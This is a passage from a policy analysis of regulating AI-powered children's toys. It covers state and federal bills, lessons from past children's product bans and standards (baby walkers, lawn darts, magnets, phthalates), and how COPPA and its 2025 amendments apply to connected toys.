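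Feldman invited the industry to write standards instead, but only ones "consistent with our statutory construction", which presumably means standards for physical hazards. The 2008 law leaves open what would happen if ASTM added rules on conversation to F963. The CPSC can reject a revision that does not improve safety, so it would have to decide whether safety includes what a toy says to a child. If it accepted the revision, California and New York might need an exemption to keep their bans. The CPSC must grant one if a state's rule gives significantly more protection without unduly burdening interstate commerce.

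### Maryland's attempt to write a standard

The most complete American attempt at a standard for AI toys was a state bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026). Delegate Derrick Coley and ten colleagues introduced it on February 12. The bill combined several of the approaches described above:

- **Results.** A toy could not produce content that was sexual, violent, discriminatory or emotionally manipulative, or that encouraged secrecy or overdependence.
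- **Design.** A toy had to have conversation filters, a way for parents to withdraw consent, secure software updates, and a "safe mode" that would shut down, reset, redirect or lock it.
- **Process.** The maker had to assess the foreseeable risks and its plans for reducing them before sale, every year after that, and after any significant change to the AI.
- **Data.** The maker could collect only the minimum needed, had to encrypt it, and could keep it for no more than 12 months without renewed consent.

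Makers also had to label the toys, publish a plain-language summary of the risks and test results, and avoid advertising a toy as an emotional companion or a substitute for a parent. A violation could cost up to $50,000 and lead to a mandatory recall.

Under the bill's content rules, a single violent or manipulative reply would have been a violation, and even a language model with good guardrails will occasionally say something it shouldn't. Read strictly, the rules might have worked as a ban, the same risk that led Newsom to veto AB 1064 in California. An attorney general might have ignored isolated slips, but a company deciding whether to sell in Maryland could not have counted on that. The word "violent" might also have covered a toy bear telling the story of Little Red Riding Hood.

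Some of the technical requirements fit AI toys poorly. Safe mode had to start whenever a toy received "potentially harmful, unknown, or prohibited inputs". Speech software often mishears small children, so unknown inputs are routine and safe mode would start often. This would be annoying if the toy only changed the subject, and would make the toy useless if it locked itself each time.

The data rules created a bigger difficulty. They forbade makers to transfer a child's data, including recorded speech, to any third party. The drafters may have meant only to stop companies from selling data, but read literally, the rule would have outlawed the usual design, in which the child's words go to another company's model. Parents also had to be able to turn off data collection without losing the toy's main features, which is hard when the main feature is conversation. A toy that ran its model on a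 built-in chip might have met both rules.

The assessment was more workable, but the bill set no pass mark for it. The maker carried it out itself and did not need anyone's approval before selling the toy. A review panel in the consumer protection division of the attorney general's office would audit AI toys and recommend changes to the law, but the bill did not specify who would sit on the panel or what they had to know. In *House Bill 1261*, Abrams (2026) wrote on the division's behalf that it prosecutes unfair and deceptive trade practices, that product safety is a different mission, and that it lacked the necessary technical expertise.

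The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) budgeted about $408,000 in the first year for four new staff (a lawyer, two technologists and an administrator). Two technologists could have examined the best-selling toys and perhaps caught the worst problems, but they could not have audited a market with more than a thousand suppliers, especially if each toy had to be re-examined whenever its model changed.

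Industry groups objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered any "toy, device, or product" that used AI or machine learning and was either marketed and sold to children or used primarily by them. Coley told the committee that the bill did not apply to household devices such as the Amazon Echo, the iPad or the PlayStation 5, but the text contained no such exemption. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that the definition would cover more products than the sponsors intended, and that publishing test results could expose trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill did not define a "significant change". That is a fair point, because model companies often adjust their models and a toy maker may not know when they do.

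TechNet also argued that families could already buy filters or get them free. That argument is much less convincing for toys than for computers, because a parent can install a filter on a laptop but usually cannot put one between a plush toy and the remote server it connects to.

Unlike the small-parts tube, a standard for conversation can also run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In *Testimony in Support of HB1261*, Yelin (2026), who works on public policy at the University of Maryland, described amendments that would have replaced the bill's content-moderation requirements with a duty to design toys to reduce foreseeable risks. Yelin thought this would avoid the strictest form of constitutional review. It would also have moved the bill from a performance standard towards a management-based one. The change may well have made the bill easier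 to defend in court, but would have given parents less assurance about any particular reply. Yelin also praised the filters and content moderation, which shows how hard it is to write a bill that is easy to defend and still gives parents that assurance.

The House committee held its hearing on March 3, and the Maryland General Assembly's official history lists no action after that. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported that the bill had died.

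### Studies and voluntary guidelines

The bill in Congress most directly aimed at the CPSC's gap is S. 5171, the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Lisa Murkowski introduced it on July 29, 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it a week later, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026). Duckworth also proposed an amendment replacing the whole text. The amended version would order a study and a plan but would not regulate any toy. Policy Soup's *S. 5171 (119th)* shows that a study and a plan were already the bill's stated purpose when it was introduced.

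Under the U.S. Senate's amended text, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, would study the risk of injury to children at different stages of development. The bill expressly includes mental, emotional and social injury, which Feldman considers beyond the CPSC's authority. The study would also cover educational results and parents' use of controls. Within two years of enactment, the CPSC and the Federal Trade Commission would have to give Congress a joint plan recommending legislation or other action, including any standards for safety or for periodic independent reviews.

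The bill would require the National Academies to start the study within six months but sets no deadline for finishing it, so the two agencies might have to write their plan before the study is finished. Even so, if the bill became law in 2027, the plan would be due in 2029, while both state bans were still in force. The plan would do at least part of the work that California and New York have not assigned to anyone. Congress would then still have to pass a law giving an agency authority over conversation, unless it left the matter to the states.

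Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act*, from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would impose duties sooner. It would require providers of certain AI systems to design them for child safety, offer parental settings and undergo independent audits.

The industry is also writing rules for itself. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) announced in March that the group was developing "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines" with its member companies and outside lawyers. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American business, has produced a risk matrix for companies that use generative AI in services for children. A working group that included toy and gaming companies spent 15 months developing it. The matrix helps a company find its own risks, much as a management-based standard would, but it does not certify products.

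ASTM does not appear to have started a standard specifically for AI toys. It has revised F3463, a guide to the safety of internet-connected consumer products, to include advice on AI. In ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard*, ASTM member Travis Norton said companies should carry out a safety assessment before selling any consumer product that uses AI. This is close to what Maryland wanted to require by law. However, a toy company can ignore the guide, because the 2008 act made only F963 mandatory.

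Voluntary rules could still give careful companies something useful to follow, and ASTM could later build on them in F963, the way a voluntary toy standard became law once before. A large brand with a reputation to protect would probably comply. An unknown seller offering a $10 talking bear through an online marketplace has much less reason to, and only a law or the marketplace could force it to comply.

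## What earlier bans and standards for children's products achieved

Governments have banned children's products or set standards for them for decades, and in a few cases there is evidence of what happened next. Estimates of emergency-room visits show how injuries from baby walkers and high-powered magnets changed as the rules changed. For lawn darts and phthalates, the best evidence is about how sellers and regulators behaved, which also matters for AI toys.

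### Baby walkers

A baby walker is a seat on wheels for infants who cannot yet walk. They can move in it at up to four feet per second, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018), so a baby can reach the top of the stairs before a parent crosses the room. *Injuries Associated With Infant Walkers* (2001), a statement by a committee of American pediatricians, reports 34 walker-related deaths from 1973 through 1998.

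Canada banned the manufacture, sale and import of baby walkers in 2004, as Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Baby Walkers* notes. The United States kept them legal but introduced design standards. From 1997, a voluntary ASTM standard required a walker either to be too wide for an ordinary doorway or to have a feature, such as rubber grips under the frame, that stops it when a wheel goes over the edge of a step. The CPSC made stair-fall protection mandatory in 2010.

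Injuries from infant walkers fell sharply. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) covers emergency-room visits from 1990 to 2014, when hospitals treated an estimated 230,676 children under 15 months for walker injuries (PhillyVoice, *Infant walkers still landing babies in the hospital*, 2018). The yearly number dropped from nearly 21,000 in 1990 to 3,200 in 2003 (University Hospitals, *Why Baby Walkers Can Put Your Child in Danger*, 2018). Over those years, all walker injuries declined by 84.5 percent and those from falls down stairs by 91 percent (Healio, 2018).

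The timing suggests that the voluntary standard caused much of this decline. *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children* cites estimates of 20,100 injuries in 1995 and 8,800 in 1999. Injuries had barely changed in the first half of the decade, then fell by more than half in four years. But parents were also becoming more aware of the danger, and fewer were using walkers.

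Comparing stair falls with other injuries helps separate these causes. Stair falls were about three quarters of all walker injuries over the whole period. If the share was similar in 1990, other injuries, such as burns from hot objects that a walker let a baby reach, must have fallen by about 65 percent. The standard did not target those injuries, so their decline is a rough measure of the effect of other factors. If stair falls had declined only that much, there would have been almost four times as many in 2003 as there were. This rough calculation may understate the standard's effect, because a walker that doesn't fit through a doorway also keeps a baby away from the stove.

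The mandatory standard made less difference. Average yearly injuries were 22.7 percent lower in the four years after it than in the four years before. Sims and colleagues attribute only part of that drop to the standard, and also mention lower walker use and fewer old walkers in homes. One would expect a smaller effect if most makers had already changed their designs before the law required it.

It is much harder to say whether Canada's ban did better. Sims and colleagues studied only American injuries, and a fair comparison would need Canadian figures from before and after the 2004 ban, adjusted for how many babies used walkers in each country. Most of the American decline came before Canada's ban. A US ban in 2004 could have prevented at most the few thousand injuries still happening each year, and old walkers would have caused some of those anyway.

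The CPSC still linked eight child deaths to walkers from 2004 to 2008, when the voluntary standard was about a decade old (Reuters, 2018). Australia also has a mandatory standard, but *Monitoring Injuries Associated with Mandated Children's Products in Australia* found 202 walker injuries in Queensland emergency data between 1999 and 2014, 42 percent of which involved a fall of at least a meter. The data do not show how many of those walkers met the standard.

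The American Academy of Pediatrics (2018) called walkers a "dangerous and preventable source of injury" despite the American standard, and it still wants a ban. Its case is stronger because walkers do not help babies learn to walk and may delay them, and because parents can entertain a baby with a stationary activity center instead. A standard that prevents most injuries may be enough for a useful product, but the remaining injuries are harder to defend when the product has almost no benefit.

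### Lawn darts

Lawn darts are heavy darts about a foot long that players throw underhand at a target on the grass. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulated such products before the CPSC existed, proposed to ban them outright. After receiving a petition against the ban, it adopted a conditional one instead. Companies could still sell lawn darts to adults as a game of skill, but had to put warnings on the darts and keep them out of toy stores and toy departments.

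The restrictions did not keep the darts away from children. From 1978 through 1986, emergency rooms treated an estimated 6,100 lawn dart injuries, according to statements CPSC (1988) published with its vote to start work on a full ban. About 81 percent of the victims were under 15, and half were under 10. Three children, aged 4, 7 and 13, had died. Children had been using the darts in all 25 injury reports that identified the users.

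The rules fell short partly because retailers ignored them. The CPSC found violations at major chains, and Sears agreed to stop selling lawn darts altogether. However, the most recent death had not involved a violation. The rules regulated only who bought the darts, so even perfect enforcement would not have stopped children from finding and throwing darts that their parents had legally bought at a sporting goods store and taken home.

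The CPSC also considered a performance standard that would have allowed darts that could not pierce a child's skull. It concluded that such a standard was not feasible, which it had to find before it could impose a ban. According to its findings, reprinted with the rule in CPSC (2016), the danger came from a combination of the dart's weight, its narrow shaft, its speed and the thickness of the skull where it landed. Parents could not easily see the danger because the tip did not look sharp.

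The agency first planned to exempt safer darts. The final rule is simpler and bans any lawn dart, meaning an outdoor device with an elongated tip, designed to land tip first. The definition excludes horseshoes, arrows and indoor darts. An inspector can apply the rule by looking at the product, without checking the age on the box.

Commissioner Carol Dawson opposed the ban in May 1988. She said she wouldn't buy lawn darts herself but was not prepared to make that choice for every other American, and she thought the agency had not yet tried everything else. Her argument was weaker than it would have been in 1970, because by 1988 the labels and sales restrictions had been in place for 18 years, and the staff had concluded that marketing the darts only to adults did not stop children from using them. Dawson abstained from the final vote, which was 2 to 0 (CPSC, 1988). Congress had passed its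 own ban on October 21.

The ban on lawn darts took effect on December 19, 1988, and applied to stock already in shops and warehouses. It did not cover darts that families already owned, and the CPSC later warned that some were still in garages, basements and second-hand stores. The trade report *Banned lawn darts recalled again* describes a British company that sold nearly 20,000 new darts on its website between 2004 and 2020, despite the ban.

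The darts stayed on sale for 16 years after the ban, but only about 1,250 were sold a year, compared with 1 to 1.5 million units a year before it. Other sellers may have added to that, but the ban clearly destroyed the mass market, and injuries presumably fell with it. How far and how quickly they fell depends on how long people kept their old darts.

### Magnet sets

High-powered magnet sets, which adults used as desk toys, reached American shops around 2009. A typical set contained 216 magnetic balls, each five millimeters across, and cost less than $20. If a child swallows two balls, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and kill the tissue between them. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) cites a study of 596 patients with magnet injuries at 25 children's hospitals. Almost half needed a procedure such as endoscopy or surgery, and nearly one in ten had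 complications such as a perforated bowel.

The toy standard, F963, already covered this hazard. A toy may not contain a loose magnet that fits in the small-parts tube and has a flux index of 50 or more. The flux index measures a magnet's strength and is the square of the magnetic field at the magnet's surface (in kilogauss) multiplied by its cross-sectional area (in square millimeters).

A five-millimeter ball has a cross-section of about 20 square millimeters, so it passes only if its surface field is below about 1.6 kilogauss. Most of the balls involved in injuries had an index of 300 to 400, which means a field of around 4 kilogauss. To comply, a company had to make the balls much weaker or too big for the tube.

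F963 seems to have worked well for the toys it covers. The CPSC reported far fewer toy recalls for magnet violations after 2010 than before. But F963 covers only toys for children under 14, so a company could sell the same magnets by labelling and marketing them for people aged 14 and over.

In 2011, CPSC staff sent violation notices to magnet companies whose labels or marketing appealed to younger children, and some improved their labels and restricted their marketing. But in spring 2012 the staff were still finding new online sellers that broke the rules, according to Ebel (2016) in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Even an accurate age label did little to protect children once the magnets were in their home. Between 2010 and 2021, the CPSC's hospital sample included 1,119 cases of people swallowing magnets that were, or probably were, of the kinds sold for amusement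 or jewelry, and only 42 of those patients were 14 or older.

The agency then tried to remove the sets from the market. By July 2012, ten of the thirteen leading distributors had agreed to stop selling them, and the staff filed complaints against the other three. Sales fell from a total of 2.7 million sets between 2009 and 2012 to fewer than 25,000 a year.

In October 2014 the CPSC issued a rule that applied the toy limit to magnet sets for all ages. The rule covered any set "intended, marketed or commonly used" for entertainment. The agency added "commonly used" so that a seller could not avoid the rule by claiming that its magnets were for something else. The agency could look at customer reviews and injury reports to find out how people used the magnets.

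The rule was written as a performance standard, but it worked much like a ban. People bought the sets because the balls were small and held together strongly, and the rule forbade that combination. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2017) observed that the limits did not categorically ban the sets but made them impossible to sell. Some companies offered sets of 2.5-millimeter balls with an advertised index below 50. Many of these failed when CPSC staff tested them because at least one ball was too strong.

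Zen Magnets, the last distributor still selling the magnet sets, argued in court that the rule was in effect a ban and that the CPSC therefore had to show that no feasible standard would work. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left that question open and struck the rule down on November 22, 2016, because the agency had not properly justified the rule even as a standard.

Ebel, who wrote the opinion, found three gaps in the agency's case. The CPSC had estimated the rule's benefits from injuries up to June 2012 without explaining why it ignored the decline in injuries after it started enforcing the toy standard more strictly. Of the 86 emergency-room reports behind its estimate, 77 only "possibly" involved magnet sets. The agency also had not considered what teachers and researchers would lose, although many had written that they used the magnets to explain subjects such as protein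 structure and geometry.

The second gap is the most worrying for anyone who wants to regulate AI toys using injury data. Doctors who remove a magnet from a child's stomach know that a magnet did the damage, though they often don't record which product it came from. But when they treat a child for burns, they have no particular reason to ask whether a toy explained how to light a match.

The court's decision created something close to an experiment by removing a rule that had already taken effect. According to the CPSC's later analysis, emergency rooms treated an estimated 2,300 cases a year from 2010 through 2013, 1,300 a year from 2014 through 2016, and 2,400 a year from 2017 through 2021. The estimate more than doubled from 1,400 in 2016, the last year of the rule, to 2,900 in 2017. The CPSC adds that cases reported to poison centers also fell while the rule was in place and rose afterwards.

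This is better evidence than the walker figures, since a gradual change in parents' habits would not have reversed as soon as a court struck down the rule. But the hospital reports did not identify the product in about three quarters of cases, and the middle period includes 2014, although the rule did not take effect until April 2015. The CPSC says companies started complying early, but its 2012 enforcement campaign had already removed most of the sets by then, so some of the decline was due to the campaign. The increase after 2016 is harder to explain without the rule.

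The CPSC issued a new rule in 2022, about ten years after it first proposed a standard. The rule has the same limit but covers more products, including magnetic jewelry and stress-relief toys for adults. It exempts magnets that companies sell only to educators, researchers, professionals or industry for use in their work, which answers one of the court's objections. In the summary given by CPSC (2022), a magnet must be too big to swallow, or so weak that internal injuries are less likely if someone swallows it. The Tenth Circuit (2025) upheld the rule.

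Until mid-2012 most sellers of magnet sets had physical shops, but by 2018 nearly all of them were online. A consultant working for the CPSC found 69 sellers on internet platforms in late 2018. When the agency looked again in 2020, only nine of them were still selling the sets, and 29 new sellers had appeared. Negotiating with thirteen distributors had been enough to empty the market in 2012, but it is unclear whether negotiation could have worked in 2020, when sellers were changing so quickly.

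### Phthalates

The closest precedent for a moratorium tied to a study is the 2008 federal law on phthalates, a group of plastic softeners. It banned three phthalates permanently and three others until an expert panel reported and the CPSC issued a final rule. The dates in CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017) show that the panel and the agency both took much longer than Congress intended.

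| Step | Deadline | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's report | April 8, 2012 | July 18, 2014 | 27 months |
| Final rule | January 14, 2015 (180 days after the report) | October 27, 2017 | 33 months |

If everyone had kept to the schedule, the rule would have been ready by October 2012, less than four years after the interim ban started in February 2009. The new rule didn't take effect until April 2018, so the interim ban lasted more than nine years.

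The CPSC eventually lifted the ban on two of the three interim chemicals, DIDP and DNOP, because the panel had found that neither posed a risk. It made the ban on the third, DINP, permanent and extended it from toys that fit in a child's mouth to all toys. It also banned four phthalates that the 2008 law had not mentioned. The panel's work thus led the CPSC to loosen some restrictions and tighten others, and lawmakers could not have known in 2008 which interim bans would turn out to be unnecessary.

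The panel could reach firm conclusions partly because it could add up the risks from different phthalates. For each one, it divided people's estimated exposure by the level at which the risk to male reproductive development was negligible. It then added the results into a hazard index, and a total above one meant that harm was possible. Three chemicals at 0.4 each would give 1.2, even though none would be a concern alone. DINP therefore stayed banned despite contributing only a small part of the total. The panel estimated that about 10 percent of pregnant women and 5 percent of infants had an index above one.

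The delay made the evidence old. The panel used a national health survey from 2005 and 2006 because it was the last one with enough pregnant women. Industry groups complained about the CPSC's reliance on "decade-old data". The staff analysed the later surveys and asked for public comment twice more, which presumably added to the delay. Exposure to one of the permanently banned phthalates had fallen considerably in the meantime. A regulator can still learn something about a chemical from an old survey, because the chemical does not change. A study of AI toys on the same timetable would describe language models that companies had stopped using years before.

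According to CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2022), the Fifth Circuit then found in 2021 that the agency had changed its main justification for the rule without giving the public a proper chance to comment, and had not weighed the costs and benefits of keeping the ban on DINP. Unlike the Tenth Circuit in the magnet case, the Fifth Circuit left the rule in force while the agency fixed these problems. The CPSC finished fixing them in December 2022, more than 14 years after Congress passed the law.

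How much any of this improved children's health is less certain. The panel found that most people's exposure to most phthalates came from food, not toys, although teethers and toys added to infants' exposure to DINP. CPSC staff argued that declining exposure showed this and similar rules were working, while the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, thought it undermined the case for the rule. Both could be partly right. Consumers had started to avoid phthalates before the law passed, and nobody has counted the illnesses the toy rules prevented.

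The phthalate ban suggests a problem with the fixed expiry dates in California's and New York's AI toy bans. If the interim phthalate ban had been limited to four years, it would have ended in February 2013, 17 months before the panel reported. A five-year ban would have ended five months before the report. The study that New York dropped from its bill was supposed to take no more than four years. The joint plan that S. 5171 would require from two federal agencies could arrive in 2029, but a delay like the panel's would push it past the end of California's ban.

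If a ban has a fixed end date, a late study leaves children without protection or forces legislators to extend the ban without the study. The open-ended phthalate ban avoided this problem, but companies could not use DIDP or DNOP in the affected products for nine years, although neither turned out to be dangerous. Because delay hurts sellers of harmless products, an open-ended ban does at least give industry a reason to want the study finished.

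New York's AI toy ban takes its definition of a children's toy, including the age limit of 12, from the 2008 law. Manufacturers had little reason to escape the phthalate rules by claiming that a toy was for teenagers, because they could use a different softener. CPSC staff thought that continuing the ban on DINP had only a minor effect on toy prices. The maker of a talking bear has much more to lose, because people buy the bear for the conversation. Manufacturers may therefore try harder to escape the definition in New York than they did under the phthalate rules.

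### When each tool worked

The standards worked where someone could measure the hazard in the product itself. A laboratory can measure a magnet's field or the percentage of a chemical in plastic, and it can roll a walker towards a step to see whether it stops. The CPSC had no such test for lawn darts and banned them all. A category ban does not need a safety test, but someone still has to measure the harm to find out whether the ban worked. Hospitals were already collecting that data for walkers and magnets. No hospital counts children who have become too attached to a toy, so unless someone starts collecting that information soon, California and New York could reach the end of their bans without knowing what the bans achieved.

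Standards also worked best where companies could remove the danger and keep the product. Companies could add grips to baby walkers or change the softener in toy ducks and still sell much the same product. A magnet set with weak magnets is hardly worth buying, so the same kind of rule removed magnet sets from shops. AI toys are somewhere in between. A company can probably stop a toy bear from discussing knives and matches without spoiling it, which makes dangerous content more like the problem of stair falls. Emotional dependence is more like magnetic strength. Remembering the child, responding warmly and always being available make a toy a better companion, but they are also why a child might come to depend on it. A strict limit on these features could amount to a ban on companion toys, even if lawmakers called it a standard.

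Bans and standards needed definitions that sellers could not avoid by relabeling a product. The eventual lawn dart ban had one, because it described the object and ignored the buyer's age. Age limits on lawn darts and magnets failed in much the same way, because adults bought the products and children got hold of them. The California and New York laws again use age to define which products they cover. A false "16+" sticker should not exempt a toy from either law, but neither covers a robot that really is for adults and ends up in a child's bedroom. The magnet cases suggest that this could happen often. Adding "commonly used" to the definitions, as the CPSC did in 2014, would help, although it would also cover some products that adults have good reasons to want.

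The last condition is that the authorities can reach the sellers. Voluntary standards and negotiated agreements worked well when a fairly small number of companies supplied the market, and few lawn darts were sold illegally once the big retailers had stopped. Online magnet sellers disappeared and reappeared faster than the CPSC could track them, and AI toys come from over a thousand companies, most of them abroad. But regulators have one advantage with AI toys that they lacked with magnets, which keep working after their seller has vanished. Most AI toys stop talking when they lose their connection to a language model, so authorities who cannot find a toy's seller may still be able to find the company that runs its model.

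## COPPA and internet-connected toys

AI toys send children's words over the internet, so they already fall under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that was not written for toys. Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a detailed rule. Its duties apply when an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, whether through a website, a phone app or a toy. COPPA doesn't ban any class of product or require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it.

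### Who has to comply, and with what

A company has to comply with COPPA if its service is directed to children under 13 or it actually knows that it is collecting a child's personal information. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, the government's current text of the rule, lists factors for deciding whether a service is directed to children, including its subject matter, characters, music and advertising, the company's marketing plans, and the ages of people who use similar services. A talking bear for ages 3 to 12 is clearly directed to children. A service that appeals to children but doesn't target them as its main audience may ask users their age and apply the rule's protections only to those who say they are under 13.

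Before collecting anything, the company must tell the parent what it will collect, how it will use the information and who else will get it. It must then get "verifiable parental consent", which requires a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is the parent. The parent can sign a form, use a payment card, talk to trained staff or show an identity document. A company that doesn't disclose the information to others can also get consent by email or text message, with a follow-up confirmation.

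The company may not require a child to disclose more information than an activity reasonably needs. It must keep a written security program and reassess the risks at least once a year. Parents can ask to see what the company has collected from their child, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The company may then end the service, which for most AI toys means the toy stops talking. Parents cannot sue under COPPA, because only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it (Egelman, 2023, *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA*).

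### An AI toy under the 2025 amendments

The Federal Trade Commission amended its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) in April 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. Suppose a company sells a plush bear for small children. The bear sends the child's voice to a speech recognition service and the resulting text to a model company, and it keeps a summary so that it can remember the child.

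A recording of a child's voice is personal information, but the amended COPPA rule includes an exception based on a 2017 enforcement policy. A company doesn't need parental consent if it collects no other personal information with the recording, uses it only to answer the child's request, discloses it to nobody and deletes it immediately. The exception might cover a doll that answers a child without keeping the recording. It doesn't cover a toy bear whose maker links transcripts to the child's account, because the link makes the transcripts personal information too. Small children also tell toys their names, which gives the company more personal information than the exception allows.

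The parent must also give separate consent before the company discloses the child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The FTC explains that a disclosure is integral if the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for. Sending the child's words to the model is integral because the bear could not reply without it, but disclosing them to train AI is not. A parent can therefore refuse to let the model company train on the child's conversations without losing the bear's ability to talk. This is probably the most useful amendment for AI toys, but it covers only disclosures to third parties. A toy maker that trained its own model on the conversations would apparently need only the ordinary consent.

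A toy maker's online notice must now name the third parties that receive children's information, so parents might learn which model a toy uses. However, the rule's definition of a third party excludes firms that support the service's internal operations and use the data for nothing else. A toy maker could argue that the company supplying its model is one of these firms and leave it out of the notice. It is unclear whether generating a toy's replies counts as support for internal operations.

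Parents may also have no say when a toy's model changes. The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) tells members that adding a new recipient of data is not in itself a "material" change that requires new consent. That makes some sense for privacy if the new recipient handles the data the same way, but a toy bear switched to another company's model may start giving quite different answers about matches.

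Biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, now count as personal information if they can be used to recognize someone automatically. Industry groups wanted the rule to cover only identifiers that a company uses for recognition. The FTC refused, partly because companies could then stockpile sensitive data for later use. It dropped a proposal to include all "data derived from voice data", which it thought might be too broad. A voiceprint that lets a toy tell two sisters apart is therefore a biometric identifier. A note that one of them sounded sad is not, though it would probably still be personal information if the company stored it under her account.

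The amended rule also explicitly bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. They must publish why they collect it, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. The rule sets no maximum retention period, and a company can start the period from the child's last use of the service. Miko would have to state a justification for its policy of keeping biometric data for up to three years. A company that sells a toy as a long-term friend has an obvious reason to keep the toy's memories for years.

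In 2024 the FTC proposed going further by barring companies from using contact details collected from a child under an exception to parental consent to prompt the child to use a service more. It dropped the proposal because it might conflict with the COPPA statute and the First Amendment, but said it remained "deeply concerned" about techniques that prolong children's time online. One nonprofit had asked the FTC to regulate AI chatbots as an engagement technique, but the FTC found the suggestions on that subject too few and too general to act on. COPPA therefore doesn't prohibit companies from selling a robot that tells a child it will be very sad if the child leaves.

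It is too early to say how well toy companies are complying. In June, two months after the deadline, *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported that apps for AI toys were tracking users and collecting personal data. That is not necessarily illegal, because COPPA allows a good deal of data collection with parental consent.

### Certification by safe harbor programs

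A company can pay a private body to certify that it complies with COPPA. The FTC approves the certifier's guidelines, which must protect children at least as well as the COPPA rule does, and the certifier reviews each member every year. These schemes are called safe harbors because a member that follows the guidelines is legally deemed to comply with most of the rule. kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* lists this "deemed compliance" as a benefit of its seal.

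Egelman describes a test of 237 Android apps that appeared to have such certification. Of these, 24 collected location or contact details without verifiable consent, and 77 sent personal information without reasonable security, such as standard encryption. Certified apps were no more likely to comply than uncertified ones. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection*, which defends the certifier PRIVO, disputes the finding, noting that PRIVO publicly lists the apps and sites it covers. The test covered apps rather than toys, and certifiers may have improved since it was done in 2018, but they still earn their fees from the companies they inspect.

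In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission called this "a clear conflict of interest" when it removed Aristotle, a certifier it had approved nine years earlier. FTC staff thought Aristotle might not be monitoring its members properly, and Aristotle withdrew after they told it that they would recommend revoking its approval. It was the first certifier removed in two decades. Aristotle's chief executive said that only "two or three small clients" had used the service in recent years, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. The results for the 237 apps suggest that the FTC removed only one small certifier in twenty years because it was not checking them closely, rather than because the others were doing well.

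The 2025 amendments tighten supervision of certifiers by requiring them to review members' security as well as their privacy practices, publish a list of the products they have certified, and send the FTC any complaints they receive about violations of their guidelines. From 2028 they must also report every three years on their technical ability to assess members. kidSAFE objected that a comprehensive security review would be beyond certifiers' competence. The FTC kept the requirement, noting that one certifier already took steps to assess security. Still, kidSAFE's objection raises some doubt about earlier certificates.

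The FTC decided against publishing the assessments, which may contain trade secrets. Certifiers might also record fewer problems if the assessments were public. A parent can find out whether a toy's app is certified, but not what the certifier found. Parents may also read too much into a seal. A COPPA certificate covers how a company handles a child's data, so a toy could earn one while giving bad advice. Truth in Advertising's *COPPA Rule Review* (2024), a consumer group's comment to the FTC, criticized how companies use and market the certification programs.

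### What happened to earlier connected toys

My Friend Cayla, a doll from Genesis Toys, faced a COPPA complaint in one country and a ban in another, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two responses. Cayla connected by Bluetooth to a phone app, which sent children's questions over the internet and returned answers. The Bluetooth connection had no password, so a stranger nearby with a phone could listen or speak through the doll.

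In December 2016 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other American consumer groups complained to the FTC about Genesis, the maker of the Cayla doll, and its speech recognition supplier, Nuance. They alleged that the companies collected children's recordings without proper notice and consent. The FTC never announced a case against either company over the doll, which stayed legal to sell in the United States.

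About ten weeks after that complaint, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned Cayla under a law against concealed listening devices. The law forbade owning, as well as selling, objects that look like something else and can secretly transmit sound or pictures. The regulator told parents to destroy the doll but said it had no plans to take action against them. California and New York, by contrast, let families keep their AI toys.

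The German regulator had an easier job than the FTC because it only had to examine the doll. Under COPPA, the FTC would have had to establish what the companies collected, what they told parents and whether the parents agreed. But the FTC might have won such a case if it had brought one, so Cayla is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a weak law. The German law was also narrow, since a maker could presumably have complied by making the recording obvious. Among today's AI toys, Curio's always-listening rocket seems closest to Cayla, while the push-to-talk Kumma might well have been legal under the German law.

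Hello Barbie also recorded only while the child pressed a button, which was on the doll's belt buckle. Mattel still withdrew the doll, without an order from any regulator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the withdrawal to privacy concerns.

In January 2018, the FTC reached its first COPPA settlement over connected toys, with the electronic toy maker VTech. The FTC alleged that VTech's Kid Connect app had collected children's information without proper notice and consent, and that the company had failed to secure its data, which a hacker accessed in 2015. VTech agreed to pay $650,000, or about a dollar for each of the roughly 638,000 children's accounts on the app. It also had to run a security program with independent audits for 20 years, but it could continue selling its toys.

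In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Apitor, a Chinese company whose robot toys are for ages 6 to 14. Children program the robots through a free app, and Android users had to turn on location sharing to use it. Apitor had built the app with a ready-made software component called JPush. According to the complaint, JPush sent the children's precise location to its own developer without their parents' knowledge, and the developer could use it for any purpose, including advertising.

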